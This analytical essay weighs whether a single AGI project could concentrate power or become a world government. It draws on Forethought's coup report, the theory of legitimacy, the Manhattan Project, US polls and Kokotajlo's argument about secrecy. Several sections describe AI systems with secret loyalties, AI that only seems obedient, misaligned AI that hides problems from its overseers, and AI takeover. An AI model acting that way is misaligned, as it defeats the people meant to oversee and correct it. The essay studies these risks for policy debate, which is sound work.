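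A technical lead could become power over everyone else only if several conditions hold. Alignment must be achievable, since otherwise the likely result is AI takeover, with no human government of any kind. The intelligence explosion must be fast and last long enough to produce an enormous advantage. It must also be concentrated, meaning that the project can keep it going without relying on outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but say only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. Their note is a work in progress, from a line of research that its author did not plan to continue.

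MacAskill and Hadshar think the danger depends on what kind of organization builds AGI first. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared its model weights. An international project would be harder for outsiders to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

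Cotra is less confident that a government could contain a company. As AI makes hacking, fraud and drone attacks easier, police forces and armies may need equally good AI to defend people. If one company is far ahead, only its AI will be good enough, and Cotra says we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that could threaten even the American military.

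MacAskill and Hadshar expect that the government would step in before things went that far. But it would have to notice in time, and a company's public products can be a poor guide to its internal models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that it had released one unusually good model and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic chose to let METR see those models and told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but a company that wanted to hide its progress would presumably do neither.

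### The case that bottlenecks would get in the way

MacAskill and Hadshar's list of possible outcomes begins with "Not much", in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects are slow to arrive, and governments cope. They do not develop this possibility, but there are good arguments for it.

A process can go only as fast as its slow parts allow. In an extreme case in Kwa's analysis, coding is half of research and extra code cannot make up for a lack of anything else, so even infinitely fast coding would only double a researcher's output. The same arithmetic applies to developing a new weapon. If design takes half the time and construction and testing take the rest, instant design would make the program twice as fast, or ten times as fast if design takes nine-tenths of the time.

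AI research does not seem to face a limit this strict. As Kwa notes, Anthropic's code output could not have risen eightfold if the rest of a researcher's work were an absolute bottleneck. But an army needs mines, factories, fuel and test ranges, while an AI company mostly needs software and computers. A project could be 30 months ahead in software and still have to wait for a factory. It would also need chips from a supply chain that runs through several countries, any of which might refuse to cooperate. These delays would affect its rivals too, but they would give governments time to respond, and the world government scenario depends on nobody responding quickly.

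The usual answer is that AI could also do the physical work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a country, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. It adds that robots would need significant technological progress before they could match people at all tasks. Someone would also have to build the robot factories, and the first ones would take about as long as factories usually do.

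A second answer, which seems stronger, is that hacking, persuasion and political strategy need little new equipment, and a project might gain influence over a state that already has factories and an army. Bottlenecks are a serious objection to the idea that one project could quickly outproduce the rest of the world, but they matter less if the project belongs to a powerful government or can control one.

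### What centralizing adds

Merging projects could increase the lead. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling a project's computing power makes its research about 1.6 times as fast, and merging three equal companies would have roughly that effect if it didn't slow the researchers down. In their Forethought analysis of a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson are more concerned about how centralizing would affect everyone else. They see three ways it would concentrate power.

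One objection is that a single centralized project would have no competitors able to expose abuse. Few people outside the leading laboratories have the expertise to notice that something is wrong with an advanced AI system, and a rival has both the expertise and a motive to speak up. Competition also gives developers a reason to show that their systems serve the public and don't secretly favor the people who made them.

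This works imperfectly today. Competitors can test each other's public models and listen to people who have changed jobs, but they cannot inspect each other's unreleased systems. Competition can also keep information from the public, as when Anthropic redacted METR's findings to avoid helping other developers. A single project would have no domestic competitors to hide such findings from, but a national project would want to hide them from foreign governments and would probably publish less. A single project would certainly lack a second group of people who understand the technology and do not report to the same boss.

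Centralizing would also give everyone else less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have strong reasons to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project might sell access too, but it would not lose customers to rivals by waiting. The faster research moves, the further behind a delay leaves the public. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months, the public falls six months behind at the ordinary speed of progress, but the equivalent of a year behind if progress is twice as fast and five years behind if it is ten times as fast. A delay that seems like reasonable caution now could later leave the rest of society with very old tools for checking what the project was doing.

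In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that competition between American companies gives other countries a better deal on AI than the United States would have to offer if it acted as one seller. A sole supplier could charge far more or refuse to sell. Countries that did not join an international project would still face this problem.

Finally, the project would become more closely tied to one government. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, but the president has limited time and attention, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each would be integrated with it. Each side would then find it harder to refuse the other. The project would also gain access to non-AI resources, which could ease bottlenecks because a government can supply the money, land and armed force that a software company lacks.

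The channels apply differently to the four kinds of single project. A dominant company or a merged one would remove competitors and could restrict access, but might remain fairly independent of the state. A national project would remove competitors, restrict access and fuse with the state. An international project would be less fused with any one government, because several would share control, but it might leave the fewest capable outsiders.

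Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know how large the overall effect would be. It depends partly on how concentrated power would become with several projects, and partly on whether rules could effectively constrain a single project. They doubt that rules would be as robust as competition, since a project might avoid the consequences of breaking a rule by changing it, whereas a company that ignores its rivals loses business.

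### Ruling without anyone's help

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, partly because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

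*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as military research, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers.

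Forethought's report identifies three risk factors. First, institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Unlike human staff, these systems would have scruples only if someone had built them in, and a strike by the people they replaced might achieve nothing. Second, AI systems might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving one person. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI, leaving everyone else unable to understand or resist what they were doing. Each factor can make the others worse. For example, a leader with exclusive access could more easily influence whom other AI systems obeyed.

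A single project makes all three more likely. It has no rival with similar capabilities and no commercial need to share its best systems. Fewer independent experts could discover a secret loyalty. A national project would also work for a head of state, who might expect its systems to be loyal to them. If the project supplied AI to the whole military, one corrupted system could compromise all of it.

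The danger does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks a head of state could seize power without a lead in AI research if the armed forces automated and their systems put the leader's orders above the law. Existing American law was written for human soldiers. He believes an automated army unconditionally loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. It would also be hard to specify exactly what the systems should do if the president and the courts disagreed about what was legal.

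Alignment research would not necessarily help, because someone trying to seize power needs an AI that faithfully does what its operator wants. The report also does not assume that alignment will succeed. Someone might seize power with an AI that only seemed obedient, and later lose that power to it.

One objection is that the technology does not exist. The report concedes this, and Davidson says that today's systems are too erratic for anyone to be sure of getting away with giving them a secret loyalty. A new test might reveal it years later, when the evidence would still be on file. The risk of later discovery should deter company executives more than heads of state, who could demand loyalty openly and claim a legal right to it.

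Filan argued that a company that had taught an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving the company too. If there were a 5% chance of this, an executive with a comfortable life might not want to take the risk. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and might already have decided that the system was safe enough to sell. But he agreed that anyone who wanted to take over would have to spread the AI faster and more widely than usual, and that a real fear of misalignment might hold them back.

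Davidson also expects a future army to contain hundreds of different AI systems and pieces of equipment, which contractors and security staff would examine for signs of foreign interference. Making all of it answer to one outsider might be too hard. He also could not think of an arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to overthrow its government. His explanation is that arms companies have needed soldiers to operate their weapons and have had competitors, and that AI could change both. This is plausible, but it leaves the closest historical comparison without an example of a company doing what the report warns about.

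The need for human cooperation would probably also disappear slowly. The report acknowledges that full automation would take time and that armies would be cautious about it. Its greater concern is a war or another emergency, when officials might deploy automated forces in a hurry and dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. This seems to be the most convincing version of the argument, because it requires only bad decisions under pressure, not an elaborate plot.

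Davidson estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up." He imagined a couple of necessary steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which would give 16% rather than 10%. He then wondered whether he should go higher, since either a company or the government might do it. He considers AI takeover about equally likely. China and Russia seem to him to be at greater risk of a coup because their leaders already face so few constraints.

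He does not think centralizing would necessarily make matters worse than they are now. Few rules currently constrain AI companies or stop a president from demanding AI without safeguards, so a single project carefully designed to prevent coups might be an improvement. He expects several well-regulated projects to be safer still. The report advises governments to avoid centralizing unless they need it to reduce other risks.

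## Who could legitimately authorize such a project?

Even if the people in charge of a single project never tried to seize power, obeyed the law, aligned their AI and shared the benefits widely, critics would still ask who gave them the right to take the risk and to make decisions that billions of other people would have to live with.

### Rights, acceptance and results

Political philosophers use "legitimacy" in two senses. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to exercise its power, and in the descriptive sense if people widely accept that it has this right. A popular dictator may be legitimate only in the descriptive sense, while a fair court that loses the public's trust may still have the right to judge. Opinion polls can therefore measure descriptive legitimacy but cannot establish whether an institution has the right to its power.

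In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A government can claim input legitimacy if the people bound by its decisions take part in making them, and output legitimacy if those decisions solve common problems effectively. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, which voters control only weakly but which can deal with problems too big for any one member state.

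The legitimacy of central banks depends heavily on results. Nobody elects the people who set interest rates, and most voters accept this as long as prices stay fairly stable. But legislatures created these banks and can change their powers, and everyone can see when inflation gets too high. Someone who defends a single AGI project by its results has to explain what would replace these safeguards.

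### The objection step by step

The legitimacy objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single AGI project would impose grave risks and lasting decisions on everyone.
2. People who face such risks and decisions have a claim to a say in them.
3. A closed project would deny them that say.
4. Such a project would therefore be illegitimate.

People who want a careful project cannot easily deny the first premise, because the danger of catastrophe is their main reason for wanting one. Those who mostly want to beat China might doubt the danger, but they expect the winner to gain lasting power over other countries. The premise fails only if AGI matters much less than either group thinks, and in that case there is little reason to centralize.

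The second premise is harder to state precisely. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined a common version of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group cannot decide by vote who should be allowed to vote, because somebody must first choose who takes part in that vote. Many democrats therefore want to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin noticed that this is circular too, because who is affected depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. For example, if Americans vote against an AGI project, it will hardly affect people in Kenya, but if they vote for it, it may affect Kenyans enormously.

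Robert Goodin's "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) concludes that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision makes sense only if it covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything, which seems extravagant for most national laws but much less so for a technology that might kill everyone.

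Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision is not enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may matter enormously to all of them, but none gets a vote. The rejected men lose nothing they had a right to, though, whereas a person killed by a misaligned AI loses their life. The objection can therefore rest on the narrower principle that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without a procedure that gives their interests fair weight.

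This narrower principle gives people a claim to representation when someone decides whether the risk is worth taking. It does not give each person a veto, because then nobody could build a power station or drive a car.

Some democratic theorists would give a say only to people who are subject to a government's laws, which normally excludes foreigners. But Yudkowsky expected the first successful project to forbid dangerous AGI work everywhere. Foreigners would then be subject to its rules, so they would have a claim to a say even on this stricter view.

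The third premise is the weakest, at least for a public project. Outsiders can decide whether a project should exist, who should lead it and what it may do, even if its work is closed to them. A legislature could debate these questions openly and then let the project keep its technical work secret, as many democracies do with weapons laboratories. Secrecy would still make it hard for voters to judge how well the leaders were doing.

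| Arrangement | Who could authorize it | Who would have no say |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant company | Its board and owners, within the law | Almost everyone else |
| Merger of companies | Their boards, with the consent of competition authorities | Almost everyone else |
| National project | In a democracy, an elected legislature | Foreigners, who are about 96% of humanity if the project is American |
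| International project | Member governments, by treaty | People in other countries, and in member countries that are not democracies |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists greater legitimacy as one advantage of a coalition of democracies over a US-only project. The table shows why, although even a large coalition would leave out most of the people at risk.

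### Rule by experts

A supporter of a single project might reply that alignment is too difficult for voters and that the people who understand it should decide. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl answered a similar argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by a wise minority "guardianship", after Plato's *Republic*, and thought that Americans had in effect accepted it for nuclear weapons. A small circle of officials and specialists made the most important decisions, with very little public control.

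Dahl took the case for guardians seriously, since nuclear strategy is highly technical and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. But he argued that governing well takes moral understanding and a steady wish to pursue the common good, as well as technical knowledge. Knowing how a warhead works gives no special insight into how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to deter an attack. Even the technical knowledge was more limited than it seemed, because nobody had any experience of a nuclear war between two armed powers.

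He also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control. Patients let surgeons make many decisions for them, but they can refuse an operation or find another surgeon. A people that hands final control to guardians may have no way to take it back.

An alignment researcher may be the best judge of whether an AGI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but has no comparable authority on whether that chance is worth taking to cure diseases ten years sooner. And if an AGI project gained a decisive strategic advantage, the public could not dismiss its leaders.

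Yudkowsky's six dimensions avoid part of Dahl's criticism, because they require a commitment to the common good as well as technical skill. A small group of guardians would still be in charge, and somebody would have to decide which candidates had the required qualities.

Dahl's argument does not show that voters would choose well. He recognized that most citizens knew little about nuclear strategy, and in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he suggested one remedy, which was to have about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, study a single issue for perhaps a year. Defenders of guardianship can also credit the experts for the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though critics can attribute this to luck.

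### Results and emergencies

The best reply to the objection is that good results might justify acting without permission. Nobody needs a mandate to pull a child out of the path of a car. If the alternative were extinction, many people would prefer an unauthorized project that saved them to an authorized one that came too late.

MIRI's version of this reply limited what the project would decide. In the comments on Yudkowsky's six dimensions, his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted a strategy that MIRI had shared in 2017. Under this strategy, an adequate project would first build an AGI with only the abilities needed for a few tasks in science and engineering, and use it to end the period of acute danger. In the stable period that followed, humanity could work out what long-term future it wanted. MIRI thought that anyone who made irreversible decisions about that future under time pressure would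 probably make catastrophic mistakes.

A project with such a narrow task needs a narrower mandate than one that plans to redesign the world. But ending the acute danger would probably mean stopping everyone else's AGI work, as Yudkowsky said, and the power to do that is already large. The stable period would begin only if the people holding this power allowed it.

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter listed conditions for the use of constitutional emergency powers. Two of them bar the people who will hold those powers from declaring the emergency and from deciding when it is over. In the Roman Republic, for example, a consul named the dictator, who then served for at most six months.

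A company that decided on its own to build AGI and shut down its rivals would meet neither condition. A national project could meet both, at least on paper, if a legislature created it by law and set a date for its authority to expire. An international project could do the same by treaty. Forethought recommends an interim arrangement of this kind, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the member states of the satellite organization Intelsat once did.

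Results can also legitimize an institution only if people see them in time to act on them. A central bank builds a record over decades, and the public can replace a bad one. An AGI project might make its most important decision only once, and if it chose badly, there might be nobody left to hold it to account. The promise of good results is therefore a reason to give a project authority in advance, through a procedure that others can accept, but a poor substitute for that procedure.

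### Do private companies have a mandate?

The other main reply is that today's companies have no mandate either. Nobody voted for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to build systems that their own employees think might cause a catastrophe. If imposing such a risk requires public permission, the present competition is illegitimate for the same reason as a closed project, and perhaps more so, because several companies are each imposing the risk without permission.

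This reply is largely right. A business does not normally need a vote to develop a product, but governments require permission for activities that could kill bystanders, such as running a nuclear reactor. Anyone who raises the legitimacy objection against a single project should therefore also want more public control over the existing companies.

Forethought argues that if there is a real chance that the first AGI project will become a world government, the weak mandate of companies is a reason to prefer a government-led project. Corporate boards have never been designed or tested to govern political power. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who would then be close to an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's governing bodies instead, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society, and the chief executive might still outwit them. If the government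 stepped in later, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect, the result would still be a public project, but one set up in haste and without other countries' involvement.

A reader replying to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that elected governments have worked fairly well, but that nobody has tried them where officeholders could seize so much power so quickly. An election gives a mandate for the powers voters knew they were granting, and a president's ordinary powers do not include permanent control over everyone else's technology.

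A single project with a veto would need a stronger mandate than competing companies do, because it would remove most of the options people have when they distrust one company. They can work for another, buy from another or ask a legislature to regulate them all. But governments could also give the existing companies a mandate without merging them, by licensing them under public rules about which risks they may take. The objection is best read as a demand for public authorization, and it does not by itself settle how many projects there should be.

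### Future minds

Yudkowsky objects to making democratic approval the test, because present voters could exclude most of the minds that will ever exist. Forethought similarly argues that most beings with moral status will live in the future, and others are animals or perhaps digital minds, so neither a coalition of democracies nor a worldwide democracy would represent them.

The argument that present voters lack the authority to make permanent decisions for the future is persuasive, since a majority alive today has no obvious right to settle the next million years. But it also applies to the leaders of an AGI project, who are people alive today too, and far fewer of them. Future minds cannot appoint these leaders, correct them or complain. The natural conclusion is that everyone should leave as much as possible undecided.

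Gregory and Maheshwari argue that democracy is incompatible with institutions that derive their authority from people who do not exist yet, such as expert panels that can veto elected officials and that voters cannot abolish. Some philosophers disagree. An AGI project that overruled the public for the sake of future generations would be an extreme case, because the people it claimed to serve could never contradict it.

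### One ruler, a hundred million people or eight billion

MacAskill and Hadshar argue for a coalition of democracies over a project that represents the whole world, partly because they calculate that including everyone would add relatively little representation. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more.

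MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the forum version of their note, names eight likely coalition members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Their arithmetic is correct for this coalition, which has roughly 750 million people. Going from one ruler to the coalition increases the number of people represented by almost nine orders of magnitude, and including everyone else adds about one more. If the coalition represented only a hundred million people, including everyone else would add almost two.

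The more important question is whether orders of magnitude are the right unit. On this scale, a dictator who shares power with nine friends achieves about as much as a coalition that admits the remaining seven billion people. A ruling party of 10,000 members would be almost halfway from a dictatorship to the coalition. Measured by the number of people added, admitting the remaining seven billion is about ten times as large a step as everything before it.

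The calculation makes more sense for its original purpose, which was to measure moral diversity. MacAskill and Hadshar value this diversity because a wider range of views makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. The second hundred million people probably add fewer new moral ideas than the first, so it is reasonable to count each further addition for less. But eight rich allies of the United States are not a random sample of humanity, and the people left out may hold views the members lack.

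A scale based on the number of people represented fails as a measure of legitimacy. Each person at risk has their own claim to a say, which does not shrink because many other people already have one. A coalition of 750 million would still leave out about 91% of humanity. It would be much better than a dictatorship, but mainly because its members could criticize leaders and vote them out. The number of people represented does not capture this, since an autocrat could also claim to represent a billion people.

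They also calculate how requiring several governments to cooperate would reduce the risk of autocracy. Suppose that at any time a democratic country's leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, assuming the leaders are independent of each other. One reader replied that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so parties would start to fight national elections for control of the project, and the member countries might all fail together. If the same political movement won in all four countries, the chance would be much closer to 20% than to 0.16%.

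MacAskill and Hadshar also write that 64% of people in 24 countries said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. They cite Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), but the 64% figure does not appear there. Pew gives a median of 31% for all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

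The 64% and 31% figures may be averages weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and Indonesia, at 77%, is also large, so a weighted average could well be near 64%. The 31% for the coalition is plausible because The Independent gives Pew's figures as 32% for the United States and 37% for the United Kingdom. If so, the 64% depends mostly on India, and only about a third of people agreed in the typical country surveyed.

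The question is also a weak guide to how people would govern an AGI project. Pew counted anyone who called either military rule or a strong leader unchecked by parliament and courts a good system. When it asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, there were only three countries where at least 1% of respondents proposed replacing it. The argument for a smaller coalition resembles the one that Dahl criticized, since it leaves people out because they might choose badly. That might be a prudent reason, but it does not answer the objection of the people left out. MacAskill and Hadshar's other reason, that the United States would not give up so much power to a global body, is more practical and probably stronger.

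### How the Manhattan Project got its approval

The Manhattan Project, which supporters of a national AGI project often take as a model, had legal authority but very little informed consent. According to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), President Franklin Roosevelt approved a large effort to explore the bomb in October 1941, after meeting with his science adviser, Vannevar Bush. He limited policy discussion to himself and five others: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush and Bush's deputy, James Conant.

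The Manhattan Project's first money came from funds the president controlled. Later the War Department hid much larger sums in the army's budget, under vague headings such as "expediting production." By early 1944 the amounts were too big to hide without help. That February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives, from both parties, what the money was for. The three agreed to get the funding through without explaining it to their colleagues. A few senators heard the same in June. Most of the 531 members of Congress voted for a program that eventually cost about $2 billion without knowing it existed.

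In 1943, Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee on waste in war spending, agreed to Stimson's request not to look into the project. He received his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. The British government had a more formal say than Congress. In a secret agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945.

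Defenders of this arrangement can point to a real emergency. Congress had declared war, the elected president was commander in chief, and scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But by the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this. The work continued with Japan as the target, and nobody outside the small circle had to approve the change of purpose. Rossiter had this danger in mind when he wrote that someone other than the holders of emergency power should decide when an emergency is over.

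Some of the project's scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read it. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration and replied on June 16 that they could think of none likely to end the war.

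Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take up the subject in 1939, then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the version of July 17. He sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. It then went to Stimson's office. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference in Germany and never saw it.

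The dissenters may still have been wrong about using the bomb on Japan. Oppenheimer's panel wrote that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions the bomb raised. This is close to Dahl's view, and it applies equally to Szilard. But the people with political authority knew too little to exercise it. Most of Congress could not debate the bomb, and the scientists who wanted a debate could reach the president only through the officials they disagreed with. A secret AGI project could have the same problem even if a legislature funded all of it.

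### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show strong support for public oversight of advanced AI in the United States, but no clear choice of who should run it. The most relevant question appears in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). In March and April 2025, 2,000 adults on RAND's nationally representative panel were asked whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose one answer from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

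The most common answer was "none of the above." Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but it could also mean distrust of every organization listed, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two. Among people who picked a form of governance, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, even though 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

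The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked a different question in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the campaigners at the Future of Life Institute. Between September 29 and October 5, the firm described the technology and the controversy over it to respondents, then asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop it. International scientific organizations came first, with national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organizations third, and the companies developing AI fourth. People who knew least about current AI, however, put the companies first. In the same survey, 65% said the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it.

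The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. A single project that went ahead before such proof existed would have difficulty claiming public approval.

When pollsters ask people to choose between government and companies, people usually prefer government. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, found that respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the question about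 who should lead on standards is probably better evidence. Gallup found more even support when it asked about rules, with 54% wanting the US government to write them and about as many wanting companies to work out a shared set.

People can want the government to be responsible for AI without trusting it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the subject. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of voters named big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019, 35% had named the companies and 58% the government.

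Some Americans also oppose government compulsion of AI companies. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,976 adults, conducted on February 25 during a dispute over whether the government should penalize Anthropic. By 53% to 29%, respondents said that AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses like domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and need not give the military full access. By 45% to 35%, they opposed forcing companies to comply through emergency laws, which a US government might use to take over AGI development quickly.

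None of these questions asked whether only one organization should build the most advanced AI. All the respondents were Americans, who would be a small minority of the people exposed to the risk. The results still suggest that the American public would accept oversight by several institutions, preferably including scientists and other countries. Support for exclusive control by a company or by the president looks weak.

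### The dispute over nationalization

In 2026, the question of public authority over AI became a political fight about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making large AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported this, though the wording of such questions can affect the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The Trump administration was considering smaller stakes. Trump described the aim as "almost a partnership with the American public," and OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Masnick 2026, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies*).

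In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for full nationalization, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. He points out that researchers at these companies put the chance of human extinction above 10% and keep working, while the public cannot see inside the laboratories and has to guess whether the warnings are sincere or a way to attract investors. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His point about visibility is stronger, because people cannot consent to a risk they have no means of judging.

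In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors free markets, argues against nationalizing AI, whether through outright government ownership ("hard" nationalization) or through equity stakes or profit-sharing ("soft" nationalization). He thinks competition is how a society discovers which ideas work. Once the government is an owner, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop, and he expects innovation and free speech to suffer. He would address the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

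Thierer's alternative could provide some of the public authorization that Ackerman finds missing, if the rules cover the most dangerous work and regulators can see what happens inside the companies. Ackerman's remedy would give voters formal ownership, but they could still know as little about the work as most of Congress did in 1944. And if the government merged the companies it owned into a single project, the only vote on it would be an American election, in which people in the rest of the world could not take part.

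## Would a small closed group make worse decisions?

Even a project with a clear mandate could be wrong about whether its AI is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) that secrecy would make this mistake more likely because so few people could notice it.

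### A few dozen people

Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, fiercer competition and being shut down. AGI would also do much of the research itself, so fewer employees would need to know about it. A few dozen people would investigate whether the newest systems were aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

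Some of those decisions would be very hard. For example, the staff might propose redesigning a system so that they could monitor its thinking, but this would take a lot of time and money and leave them with a weaker system. The leaders would have to judge whether the worry justified the redesign while the existing system seemed to be behaving well. The White House could ask outside experts, but each of them might leak the secret, so Kokotajlo expects it to ask very few.

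Developers can find and fix many alignment failures by trial and error. But in the worst failures, the system tries to stop people from noticing the problem. Kokotajlo thinks even one such failure could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its overseers and they have already given it wide access. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AGI that the small group believes is aligned.

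He used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would start an intense race, which would be won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a project announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. If so, secrecy mostly keeps information from people at home who might object.

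Kokotajlo had also thought openness meant publishing everything, including the model weights. He came to prefer a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do and outside scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights. He had assumed that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

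Kokotajlo's reasoning is weakest about competing companies. They probably know less about each other's secrets than Soviet spies knew about Los Alamos, so a competitor could still learn which research directions work from evidence published for safety reasons. He accepts that openness has drawbacks but thinks it is worthwhile because 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking whether the systems were safe. It is worthwhile only if a small closed group would miss problems that a larger and more varied one would find.

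### Janis's theory

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from four American disasters: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up as another failure. Before the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy's advisers accepted a CIA plan with little criticism, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had serious doubts, said little about them in meetings.

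*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) sets out the full theory, which has 24 variables. The most important condition for groupthink is cohesion, the members' attachment to the group. Groupthink is more likely if the group is isolated from outsiders, if its leader pushes a preferred answer, if it lacks a methodical way to make decisions, or if its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress and recent failures also increase the risk.

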